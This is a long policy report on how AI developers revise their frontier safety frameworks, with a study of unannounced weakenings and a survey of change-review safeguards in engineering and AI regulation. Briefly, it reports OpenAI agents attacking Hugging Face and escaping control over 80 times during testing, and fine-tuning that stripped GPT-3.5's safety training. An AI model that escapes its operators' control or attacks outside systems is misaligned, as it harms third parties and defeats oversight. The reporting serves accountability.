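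Anthropic also argued that its old thresholds had not worked as planned. They were supposed to produce clear evidence that would persuade governments and rivals to act. Claude passed most of the quick biology tests, so Anthropic could no longer show that the risk was low, but the results did not show that it was high. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and stronger models are available before such trials finish. At the highest levels, the necessary safeguards might be impossible for one company, and RAND describes its strictest security standard as "currently not possible".

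Williams and Freund think the collective problem is real, but they doubt that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they prefer an open revision to a promise it would not have kept. They point out that the old policy discouraged Anthropic from admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could trigger a pause. But they think the change makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause by a leading developer might also have pushed governments to act, whereas a report explaining why the company is continuing probably will not.

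Thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* agrees that Anthropic was right to announce the change in advance, but argues that it still broke promises others had relied on. Anthropic can correctly answer that the policy's text had made the promise conditional since 2024 through its exception for rivals, but Williams and Freund note that many people thought the commitment was binding and that Anthropic did not correct them. Announcing the change early also repairs only part of the damage. Someone who joined the company because of the promise did so before the announcement, and a government deciding whether to rely on voluntary limits now has a reason to expect that companies will withdraw them.

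Anthropic later slowed down even without the commitment. On 30 November Dario Amodei, its chief executive, announced that it had paused the general release of new frontier models and would start training its next one in January instead of November. It would also wait 14 days before using a new model for research on its successors, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei still called a general halt to AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Exame's *Dona do Claude adia treinamento da próxima geração de IA* (2026) reports that the delay was precautionary, could be extended, and did not stop smaller-scale research.

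Six weeks is too short to show that a company could survive a long pause while its rivals continue, but it does show that a leading developer can accept a costly delay without waiting for the others. Anthropic could therefore have kept a limited duty to delay in its policy, such as a fixed waiting period after crossing a threshold. Williams and Freund suggested other modest commitments, including minimum spending on the Roadmap's goals and board approval before the release of very capable models. The November delay was voluntary, so Anthropic can end it without breaking any rule.

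### Deliberate, reasoned, recorded and entitled

By the test in the first section, Anthropic clearly removed the pause commitment deliberately, and it was entitled to do so. The company wrote the policy, and its board approves changes after consulting the Trust.

Anthropic documented the main change well but the details less well. It published its reasons and kept the old versions online. But its website offers marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 and none for 3.0, the largest rewrite. The changelog entry for 3.0 is two sentences long and refers readers to the announcement, which Zhu found did not mention every change.

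The reasons are strong for some changes and weak for others. Anthropic's argument about rivals is a serious case for dropping an unlimited promise because it addresses the hazard: pausing alone could leave the world less safe. The argument was also a forecast, since Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had "not yet arisen".

The same argument does not justify dropping the requirement for an affirmative case for models that can do an entry-level researcher's work. Documenting how Anthropic had controlled its own models would not have put any competitor ahead. Risk Reports now contain much of this analysis, but the old rule required Anthropic to explain how it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic can now conclude in a Risk Report that the risk is high and still approve going ahead.

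## Twelve AI developers: measuring changes that were not announced

Anthropic explained at length in its announcement why it was giving up its commitment to pause. The same revision altered dozens of smaller commitments, and readers could find most of those changes only by comparing the old and new texts. In a September 2026 study, Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, made such comparisons for seven developers and counted how many changes the companies' own announcements had identified. The count matters because outsiders cannot tell whether an unannounced edit was meant to change the threshold.

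### How the study counted changes

Zhu collected the public safety frameworks of all twelve developers that have published one (43 texts), along with anything each company had written about its revisions. Five developers (Amazon, Cohere, G42, Magic and NVIDIA) had never issued a second labelled version, so the results come from the other seven.

Those seven developers had made 19 revisions, and Zhu traced 12 of them commitment by commitment. Five of the others, all Anthropic's, came with a redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit. Zhu treated these as fully disclosed. Zhu did not trace the last two, one by Anthropic and one by Google DeepMind.

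A commitment is any statement in which a company commits itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". For each commitment in the older text, Zhu looked for a counterpart in the newer one and recorded whether the company had kept, strengthened, weakened, removed or moved it. New commitments formed a sixth group. The comparison produced 710 entries.

A change counts as material if it alters a commitment's scope, its threshold or trigger, who carries it out, how strong the obligation is, what the company discloses, or what follows from a result. Rewording at the same strength does not count. Dropping an item from a list introduced by "including" is material because the list guaranteed that item, but dropping one from a list of examples is not.

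Zhu then considered whether someone who read only the company's account would learn that this commitment had changed, and in which direction. The question had three possible answers.

| Category | Change | The company's account |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | Meta had ruled out releasing high-risk models, and now allows it if safeguards bring the risk down to moderate | The change log gives the old rule and the new one |
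| Partially announced | Microsoft had promised to discuss improving its framework every six months, and now promises to do so at least every twelve | "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations" |
| Silent | OpenAI replaced a commitment to enable outside research and government access with a discretionary clause on outside evaluation | None of the twelve listed changes mentions it |

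The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account fails to identify. Zhu calculates it in two ways, depending on how to treat partial announcements:

- Strict rate = (silent + partially announced) ÷ all material changes
- Lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

Zhu found 32 material changes in Google DeepMind's September 2025 move from version 2.0 to version 3.0, of which DeepMind had announced 8, partially announced 11 and not mentioned 13.

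- Strict rate: (13 + 11) ÷ 32 = 75 per cent
- Lenient rate: 13 ÷ 32 = 41 per cent

Of the same 32 changes, 17 weakened, removed or relocated a commitment, seven strengthened one and eight added one. DeepMind fully announced eight of the 32, three that strengthened a commitment and five that added one, but none of the 17 that weakened, removed or relocated one.

### Two-thirds or three in ten

The table gives the eight traced revisions for which the company published some account. Naver is a South Korean internet company.

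| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partially announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, Beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
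| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

The 95 per cent interval is 59 to 69 per cent for the strict rate and 26 to 35 per cent for the lenient one. The difference between the two rates is the 134 changes, about a third of the total, for which a company named the subject but did not say what it had done.

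Long accounts were not much better at identifying changes. Anthropic's account of version 3.0 was more than 14,000 words long and had a strict rate of 67 per cent, while DeepMind's account of version 3.1 was 358 words long and had the lowest rate of the eight. Accounts with more separate items tended to identify more of the changes, although eight revisions are too few to measure this well.

Zhu also counted the direction of change, this time including revisions that came with no account. Of 306 material changes to existing commitments, 230, or 75 per cent (interval 70 to 80), weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. Zhu counted an edit as a weakening if it strengthened a commitment in one respect and weakened it in another. Without these mixed cases the share is 70 per cent. Adding the 173 new commitments to the total lowers the share from 75 to 48 per cent. None of these figures measures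 how far safety has declined, because the count gives a trivial commitment the same weight as a vital one, and some commitments deserve to be weakened.

Companies were less open about weakenings. On the strict measure, 70 per cent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 per cent of strengthenings.

### DeepMind's missing number

In one of its 17 weakenings, DeepMind removed the doubling and the 2020–2024 baseline from its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

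The baseline years were part of the definition, even if the doubling was only an example, as DeepMind could fairly reply. Without those years, the baseline can shift. Suppose progress ran at 10 units a year until 2024, rose to 16 in 2025 and reached 20 in 2026. The 2026 rate is double the old baseline, but someone who used 2025 as the baseline would find a rise of only 25 per cent.

A second edit to the same sentence has received less attention. In version 2.0, Google DeepMind (2025) applied the threshold to a model that "can or has been used" to accelerate research this much. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) applies it only to a model that "has been used" to do so. A model with the ability therefore no longer crosses the threshold until the acceleration has happened. DeepMind says it relies on its own rate of progress as evidence because it does not expect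 outsiders to put much more effort into AI research than it does. That supports measuring DeepMind's own progress, but it doesn't explain why DeepMind should wait until the acceleration has happened.

Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) wrote in the announcement, *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, that DeepMind had "sharpened" its definitions of capability levels. Zhu counts the change as partially announced because a reader would learn that the definitions had changed but not that this one had become vaguer. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) did not restore the number or the years.

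Other parts of DeepMind's framework became stricter. Version 3.0 added a threshold for harmful manipulation and extended safety reviews to large internal uses of models that can accelerate AI research. Version 3.1 introduced a lower tier of thresholds for less extreme risks and raised the recommended security for several dangerous capabilities. Zhu found ten changes in version 3.1 that strengthened the framework and six that weakened it, and DeepMind again did not fully announce any of the changes that weakened it. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a newsletter analysis, described the update as an improvement overall but called its new governance section thin.

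Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) separately reached similar conclusions about version 3.0 in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They scored the twelve developers against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. DeepMind lost marks for replacing the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function", and for letting the risk already posed by competitors' models influence its release decisions. The second change was smaller than it sounds, because version 2.0 already allowed DeepMind to adjust its recommended security levels based on other widely available models.

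### xAI's revisions without an account

Zhu traced four revisions by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, and found no published account of any of them. Stelling and colleagues compared the February and August 2025 versions. In February, xAI committed to outside testing of its safeguards and to notifying law enforcement immediately in some cases. In the August version, xAI dropped the testing commitment and wrote that it "may notify" law enforcement.

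The policy xAI (2025) published that August did contain a numerical limit. xAI could release a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risk from misaligned models. In June 2026 xAI replaced the limit with a general criterion that includes a "margin of security".

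Dropping this threshold may have done little harm, since a model that lied 49 per cent of the time would have passed. xAI's new policy (2026) uses terms from the European Union's code of practice, so the company may have been adapting its policy to the code. But xAI did not publish its reason, so outsiders cannot tell whether it dropped the test because the test was bad or because it wanted to avoid being tested.

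Zhu's silent revision rates exclude xAI because it gave no account of its changes to compare them with. If all 88 of xAI's material changes counted as silent, the strict rate would rise from 64 to 71 per cent (340 ÷ 480) and the lenient rate from 30 to 43 per cent (206 ÷ 480). Yet 65 per cent of xAI's changes to existing commitments weakened them, compared with 78 per cent for the other six developers together.

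Zhu found nine files that companies had replaced without changing the version number. Most of the differences were trivial, such as a corrected surname, but Meta had narrowed the scope of version 1.1 of its framework. It had covered models that match or exceed the most capable ones available, and after the edit it covered only those that exceed them. Two people could therefore have cited version 1.1 correctly and disagreed about whether it applied to a model that only matched the most capable ones.

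### How far to trust the numbers

Zhu, the study's only author, wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases. Claude, Anthropic's model, did the first round of coding under Zhu's direction. Claude models also did the independent checks, so no second person has tested the judgements. Relying on Claude is awkward because Anthropic's two traced revisions supply 165 of the 392 changes behind the main rates. Zhu has published the texts, the rules and every coding decision, so other researchers can repeat the work.

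To check the coding, two other Claude models coded a sample of 50 entries. They agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which way they went, but much less on how fully a company had announced them. Agreement there was about 0.6, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, which is below the usual minimum of 0.667 for even tentative conclusions. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or partially announced. The two models' strict rates for the sample, 52 and 55 per cent, were still close to Zhu's 58 per cent.

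The lenient rate has been much less stable than the strict rate. After Zhu re-examined the disputed entries, the lenient rate fell from 53 to 30 per cent, while the strict rate fell only from 67 to 64. Most of Zhu's changes to disclosure class were from silent to partially announced, and the strict rate counts both. "About two-thirds were not fully identified" is therefore a safer finding than "three in ten were not mentioned".

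The rate also depends on how finely the coder divides a document. If a company relaxes three related rules in a section and mentions none of them, that is three silent changes, or one if the coder counts by section. Counting by section lowers the strict rate to 49 per cent and the lenient rate to 20 per cent.

It is unclear from the study whether 64 per cent is high, because nobody has made the same measurement for aviation manuals, reactor orders or drug guidance. The Energy Department removed about two-thirds of the text of its reactor orders without telling the public, so AI developers may not be unusually secretive.

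### Why weakenings get less notice

Zhu considers two explanations from the study of organisations. One is structural secrecy, Vaughan's idea from the Challenger case that specialisation stops people from seeing the whole. On this account, the staff who write a changelog describe the themes they worked on and overlook individual commitments that changed. This would leave many changes unannounced, but it doesn't explain why weakened commitments would go unannounced more often than strengthened ones.

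The other explanation is decoupling, an idea Zhu takes from the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan and the organisation scholar Nils Brunsson. An organisation may keep the structure it shows outsiders separate from what it does. It would then publicise its new protections and say little about the ones it had relaxed. Zhu thinks this explanation fits the difference between weakenings and strengthenings better, but does not conclude that anyone meant to hide anything. The people who write changelogs may just be proud of what they have added.

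The case for decoupling is weaker than the headline comparison suggests. On the lenient measure, companies left out 33 per cent of weakenings and almost as many strengthenings, 30 per cent. The difference is mainly in vague, partial announcements, which covered 37 per cent of weakenings but only 22 per cent of strengthenings. DeepMind's "sharpened" and Microsoft's "adjusting" are typical of the wording. Companies also failed to fully identify 62 per cent of their new commitments, which they had good reason to advertise. The incomplete disclosure is probably due mostly to inattention, and partly to reluctance to write the word "weaker".

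The evidence on direction is also fairly thin. Weakenings were less visible than strengthenings in seven of the eight revisions, but some of those comparisons involve only two or four strengthenings. If direction made no difference, a result at least this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 28.

### Vague promises are hard to weaken

A company could keep its silent revision rate low by making only vague commitments, which leave little for a later edit to change. The scores from Stelling and colleagues suggest that this is a real concern, ranging from 8 per cent for Cohere to 34 per cent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Every developer scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk it would accept in terms outsiders could check.

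Higher scores seem possible, since a developer that adopted the best practices found among the twelve would score 54 per cent. But the assessment covers only published text, and a company might tighten its internal procedures while simplifying the public document. The two studies are most useful together, because one measures how much a company commits to in its framework and the other measures how openly it changes that framework. Stelling and colleagues praised Anthropic for its full explanation of version 3.0, but by Zhu's count that explanation did not identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

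### A duty to list every change

Two sets of rules now cover revisions. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10^26 computing operations. They must review their frameworks at least once a year. If they make a "material modification", which the law does not define, they must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

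According to Zhu's summary, companies that sign the European Union's code must assess their frameworks at least every twelve months, attach a changelog to each update explaining how and why the framework changed, and send the update to the EU's AI Office within five business days.

A company can meet either duty without listing the individual commitments it changed. A justification gives the reasons for a revision, and a line such as "adjusting the update cadence" arguably describes how the framework changed. The strict rate was 60 per cent for the three revisions completed before the Californian law took effect on 1 January 2026 and 67 per cent for the five completed after. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made anything worse, but there is no sign yet that it has helped.

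In December 2025 xAI (2025) renamed its policy and declared that it complied with the California law. Six months later xAI made 44 material changes to the policy, and Zhu found no published justification for them. It is unconfirmed whether xAI published one elsewhere, or whether the state considers the revision a material modification.

Legal minimums may also lead developers to weaken promises that used to exceed them. Microsoft cited its regulatory obligations when it moved from discussions every six months to yearly ones. DeepMind had promised that its framework "will be updated" at least once a year, but version 3.1 promises only that it "will be reviewed", which is closer to California's wording. DeepMind's six-item list of updates does not include this change.

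Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, with its direction, so that readers can check the list against the text. NASA's remedy for merged manuals, in which the senior organisation lists every "shall", works on the same principle. This would take little work. For version 3.0, DeepMind would have had to write 32 entries, and its staff presumably knew about most of those changes.

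The developer would still decide which changes were material and whether each was a strengthening or a weakening, so it could call a weakening a clarification. But a false entry is easier to challenge than a missing one. California already forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith.

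Publishing a redline would automatically satisfy Zhu's proposal, which may be the proposal's weak point. Zhu traced only one redlined revision, Anthropic's move from version 3.0 to 3.1. The redline marked all five material changes, including two that the company's written summaries had not fully identified. But it marked the new version number, the new date and other minor edits in the same way, and for two of the five material changes Anthropic did not publish whether the commitment had become stronger or weaker.

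## Safeguards that reopen the safety question after a change

A full list of edits would show readers that a developer had moved a threshold, but often only after the new text was in force. Other safeguards apply earlier. They require that when somebody changes a system, its purpose or the organisation that runs it, a named person decides whether the old safety evidence still holds. Engineers have used such rules for decades. AI versions are newer, and the European Union has already postponed some of its own.

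### Tracing requirements and reviewing changes

Requirement tracing links each requirement to its reason and to the higher-level requirement it came from. These links are most useful when somebody wants relief from a requirement. In NASA's waiver guidance, one of the first steps is to find out which organisation set the requirement. Applicants must then name any parent requirements affected, explain why the project cannot or should not comply, justify an alternative, assess the remaining risk, and state which level of management will accept it. NASA also wants them to explain why the requirement exists, "if known". That qualification is realistic because reasons can get lost when a system changes hands.

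Tracing also reveals who else relies on a requirement. Suppose the waterworks sized its floor drain assuming the pump would leak no more than 5 millilitres an hour. An engineer who looked only at the pump could raise the limit and overload the drain. NASA tells the next level of management about a proposed waiver because a higher-level risk analysis may depend on the requirement.

The FAA's 1997 record on the 737's rudder cables is modest evidence that tracing works. Specialists reviewed the design again for the MAX, as the record required, but a manager overrode their objections.

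Since 1992, American plants that handle highly hazardous chemicals have had to review changes before making them, a practice called management of change. Before a plant changes its chemicals, equipment or procedures, it must set out the technical basis, the effect on safety, how long the change will last and who must authorise it. It must also train the affected workers before restarting. The rule exempts a "replacement in kind", which means replacing a part with one that meets the same design specification. So fitting an identical seal to a pump needs no review, but switching the same pump from water to petrol does.

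The explosion at Flixborough, an English chemical works, is the classic argument for safety reviews of plant changes. In 1974 staff removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe, without proper design calculations. According to the official inquiry, the pipe failed two months later, and 28 people died. The post of works engineer was vacant, and none of the senior staff had the expertise to recognise the flaw. Accidents like this show the harm an unreviewed change can do, but they can't show how many disasters reviews prevent, because there is no accident to investigate when a review stops a dangerous change.

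Under ASEMS Online's guidance for British defence projects, teams must update the hazard log and the safety case whenever they update the evidence for accepting a risk. They must also consider the system's total risk, because it can grow even when each change looks acceptable on its own.

### Waivers that expire

If the depot's waiver expires automatically, the pump must stop after three weeks unless somebody signs again, which puts the delay on record.

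An expiry date achieves little if renewal is easy. Each of Mulloy's waivers of the Shuttle's launch constraint covered a single flight, and he issued six in a row. A stricter scheme would make each renewal harder than the last. The depot's engineer might approve the first three weeks and the director the next three. Any further renewal would need new test results and an outside inspector's agreement.

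NASA grants permanent relief from a requirement only as an "exception", when the requirement is irrelevant or cannot apply. A rule about crew seats, for example, does not apply to a satellite, so nobody needs to reconsider that exception every year. Under NASA's guidance, difficulty, expense and lack of time are not grounds for an exception.

### When the organisation changes

A reorganisation can remove the people who operate a safeguard while leaving the equipment and rules unchanged. Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) attaches 36 standard conditions to every nuclear site licence, according to 39 Essex Chambers' *The Nuclear Regulatory Review and Nuclear Site Licensing* (2026), and the last covers this danger. It requires the operator to keep enough money and staff for safe operation and to control "any change to its organisational structure or resources which may affect safety",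 as quoted in ONR's *LC 36*, a guide for inspectors.

The operator grades each proposed change by its importance to safety and documents why the change is safe. ONR can require the operator to submit its procedures for approval, and can order it to halt a reorganisation.

To judge a change, the operator needs a "nuclear baseline", a record of the structure, staff and skills required to manage nuclear safety. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) treats this baseline as the foundation for assessing reorganisations. Suppose it calls for six engineers who understand the cooling system, and a merger of two departments would leave four. Before the merger, managers must work out what the other two do and who will take over their work. The same applies if two engineers retire and the company decides not to replace them, even though that isn't usually called a reorganisation. The industry has its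 own guide, the Safety Directors Forum's *Nuclear Baseline and the Management of Organisational Change* (2025), which ONR considers consistent with its own guidance.

It is hard to measure how many accidents this condition has prevented, but the condition covers a kind of change that safeguards in several other fields failed to catch. Under a similar rule, Hegseth would have had to justify his cuts to the Pentagon's test office on safety grounds. The condition's main weakness is that the operator is the first to judge whether a change "may affect safety".

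### OpenAI's change of corporate form

OpenAI began as a Delaware nonprofit. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI are "all of humanity", so the state had a say when OpenAI proposed a restructuring that would have ended the nonprofit's control of the business. After pressure from Delaware and California, OpenAI kept the nonprofit in control and put the business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public mission.

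The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists the commitments the state obtained in return for not objecting. The California Attorney General (2025) signed a more detailed agreement with OpenAI. The table combines the main safety conditions from both.

| Trigger | Who acts | What they must or may do |
|---|---|---|
| A decision about safety or security | The company's directors | Consider only the mission, and ignore shareholders' financial interests |
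| A planned release | The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee | May require protections or halt the release, even if OpenAI's risk thresholds would allow it |
| A material change to the committee's authority | The nonprofit | Notify California in advance |
| A change of control or mission, or a loss of the nonprofit's right to appoint the company's directors | The nonprofit | Give California 21 days' written notice before consenting |
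| Each quarter | Senior company managers | Be available to meet California's attorney general |
| One year after the restructuring | The nonprofit | Have at least two directors, including the committee's chair, who are not on the company's board |

The committee's power to halt a release matters most, because it makes OpenAI's own thresholds a minimum. However, the agreement protects the committee's members better than it protects the written standard, since edits to the Preparedness Framework are not among the changes that require 21 days' notice.

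The wording of the mission also matters. The Conversation's *OpenAI has deleted the word ‘safely' from its mission* reports that OpenAI dropped the word from the mission statement in its tax filing for 2024. The practical effect is uncertain, because the agreement protects the wording in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, not in its tax forms. The company must also publish the OpenAI Charter, a separate statement of its principles.

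Critics doubted from the start that the nonprofit would use its powers. Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The *OpenAI Report Card*, which campaigners published a year after the deal, found that OpenAI had met the deadline for a second independent director by appointing Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026. But nine of the nonprofit's 11 directors still sat on both boards. It is unconfirmed whether the committee has ever halted a release.

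The committee oversees both development and releases, but the strongest power the agreement explicitly gives it is to halt a release. No release decision had come up when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during testing.

In November, California sued OpenAI. The Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that the company admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. OpenAI replied that it had been transparent and that the suit singled it out for a problem every major developer has found (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). Delaware has also subpoenaed the company (Baker, 2026, *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*).

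If California's allegations are correct, the state did not get the information it wanted from a year of scheduled meetings. It sued under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, which do not depend on the 2025 agreement.

### The EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places most duties on a system's "provider", usually the company that develops it and puts it on the market. Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must carry out a conformity assessment, which checks it against the law's requirements, such as those on accuracy, data and human oversight.

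The Act requires a new assessment after a substantial modification, which it defines as a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the Act's requirements or alters the purpose the provider had assessed. Retraining a hiring tool could qualify if the provider had not planned for it and it made the tool less accurate. Using the same unaltered tool to choose whom to dismiss could also qualify.

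Another company becomes the provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or gives an ordinary system a new purpose that makes it high-risk. The original provider must then supply the information the new one needs, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses. This rule deals well with the problem of the second-hand pump, because whoever decides to use the pump for petrol becomes responsible.

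General-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, have a separate test. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, a company that modifies such a model becomes the provider of the modified version if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the original took 3 × 10^24 operations, the threshold is 10^24 operations. The new provider's duties cover only the modification. A company that cannot find out or estimate the original figure uses a threshold of a third of 10^25 operations for models the law regards as posing systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for others.

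The one-third line is easy to apply but is a weak indicator of danger. In 2023 Xiangyu Qi and colleagues undid the safety training of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples, for less than 20 cents. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the line at first. The rule on new purposes fills part of the gap because it applies however little computing a change requires.

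The high-risk rules were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them. The Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The law firm Cooley explains that the technical standards companies needed to show compliance were not ready. That was a fair reason, and the legislators acted openly, although the delay took effect only six days before the old deadline.

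The delay also lets more systems qualify for an exemption. A high-risk system already on the market when the rules start does not have to comply until its design changes significantly, so the exemption can cover any system launched before December 2027. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

### High-impact AI in US agencies

American civilian agencies follow the Office of Management and Budget's memorandum M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025). It replaced a 2024 memo that had separate categories for "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI. JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies* describes the single new category, "high-impact", as simpler and narrower. The category covers AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions that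 significantly affect people's rights or safety, whether or not a human oversees them.

For these uses, agencies must carry out seven minimum practices:

- test the system before using it
- write an impact assessment
- monitor the system in use
- train its operators
- provide human oversight
- offer people a review or appeal
- collect feedback from users and the public

The impact assessment resembles the fuel pump's acceptance record. Someone at the agency who did not help develop the system must review it, and the person who accepts the risk must sign it. The assessment must also set out how the agency will reassess the system after a "significant modification", which includes a significant change to the system's context, scope or intended purpose.

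An agency's chief AI officer can waive a practice for a particular system if following it would increase the overall risk to safety or rights, or would create "an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations". The officer must base the decision on a written risk assessment, report it to the Office of Management and Budget within 30 days, and reconsider it if the conditions of use change significantly. The agency must normally publish a summary, so the public should learn more about these waivers than about any granted by the Pentagon's Barrier Removal Board.

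The officer must also certify each waiver every year. This is weaker than automatic expiry, because the memo does not state that an uncertified waiver lapses. Pilot programmes of "limited scale and duration" are exempt from the practices if the officer approves them, but the memo sets no maximum size or length.

Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop contacted 28 agencies for *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* and found hardly any waivers. The one it described excused a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory from independent review, even though the Energy Department had classed the tool as not high-impact, which meant it needed no waiver.

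Reclassification was more common. The Energy Department moved two Microsoft Copilot tools out of the high-impact category, and the Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. These decisions may well be correct, since an office assistant is rarely the principal basis for a decision about safety. But they make a low number of waivers poor evidence of compliance. Five departments, including Health and Human Services, had published no updated inventory.

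The deadline had some effect. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact systems in use and stopped using four others. The Labor Department said it had paused or discontinued any system that fell short.

### From summarising records to triaging patients

Suppose a government hospital uses a model to summarise medical records, and doctors read each summary alongside the full record. In tests, 98 per cent of the summaries included every important fact, above the hospital's threshold of 95 per cent. The emergency department then proposes using the same model to read waiting patients' records and mark each patient urgent or not urgent.

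A model's score for writing summaries is almost no guide to how well it will identify urgent patients. Accuracy alone is also a poor measure of the new task. If 20 patients in every 1,000 are urgent, a model that marks everybody "not urgent" is right 98 per cent of the time and misses all 20. The consequences of an error change too. A doctor could notice a fact missing from a summary, but a patient wrongly marked "not urgent" might wait hours to see a doctor.

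The hospital therefore needs a new threshold, such as missing no more than one urgent patient in 100. If there were no misses in 300 urgent cases, the rule of thumb used earlier for vaccine side effects would put the highest plausible miss rate at 3 ÷ 300, or 1 per cent. With 20 urgent patients per 1,000, the hospital would need about 15,000 patients' records to find 300 urgent cases.

| Rule | Summarising records | Triaging patients |
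|---|---|---|
| Management of change | Approved on the assumption that a doctor reads the record | New review, because the assumption no longer holds |
| M-25-21, in an American government hospital | Probably not high-impact | Presumed high-impact, so the seven practices apply unless the agency waives them or shows in writing that the definition does not fit |
| EU AI Act, in a European hospital | Probably not high-risk | Emergency triage is high-risk, and the hospital becomes the provider |

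The American hospital's chief AI officer could reasonably waive an appeals process that would delay urgent treatment, but waiving the tests would be much harder to justify. The officer could also approve a small pilot, which might be a sensible way to collect evidence if nurses still assessed every patient themselves.

If the European hospital begins the new use before December 2027, its system may count as an existing one. The high-risk rules would then apply only after a significant design change or, for a public authority, in 2030. The hospital could therefore re-scope the system during the delay without the check meant for such a change, although medical device law might still require approval.

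None of these rules helps if nobody notices the change. Busy nurses might start using the summaries to decide whom to see first, without anyone proposing it, updating the software or filling in a form. M-25-21 partly addresses this by requiring agencies to monitor for changes in how people use a system. To catch such a change, the hospital would have to monitor how the nurses use the summaries as well as what the model writes.

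### When a review delays a repair

Rules that reopen the safety question can discourage people from making a system safer. Suppose the triage model is in use for 15,000 patients a month, of whom 300 are urgent. It misses 2 per cent of the urgent patients, or six a month. The developer has an update that should halve this to three. A four-month review would mean 12 more missed patients.

Boeing's managers acted on this incentive when they rejected a backup airspeed reading for the 737 MAX, partly because it might have led to simulator training. The EU's exemption for existing systems creates a similar incentive, because an owner who significantly improves an old design loses the exemption and must meet all the high-risk rules.

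But nobody knows whether an update is an improvement until somebody tests it. Retraining that helps the model recognise heart attacks might make it worse at recognising meningitis in children. Dropping the review would speed up harmful updates as well as good ones.

A better solution is to agree on the review in advance. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with a medical device. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make, how it will make and test them, and their likely benefits and risks. If the FDA approves the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

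For the triage model, the plan might allow retraining every three months on recent records. Each new version would have to catch at least as many urgent patients as the old one, overall and in every age group, on a test set the developer had not used for training. If a version failed, the hospital would keep the old one. The update that halves the misses could go into use within days of passing.

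Under a comparable provision in the AI Act, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. M-25-21 encourages agencies to streamline approvals for closely related uses with similar risks. Its first ground for a waiver also covers cases where following a practice would make people less safe.

Pre-agreed plans have limits. The regulator approves the test before seeing the results, and the manufacturer then runs it, so a badly chosen test could let through a series of harmful updates. A plan also cannot cover a problem that nobody foresaw. Under the FDA's guidance, the changes must keep the device within its intended use, so a plan for better summaries could not authorise triage, and the hospital would still need its 15,000 records.
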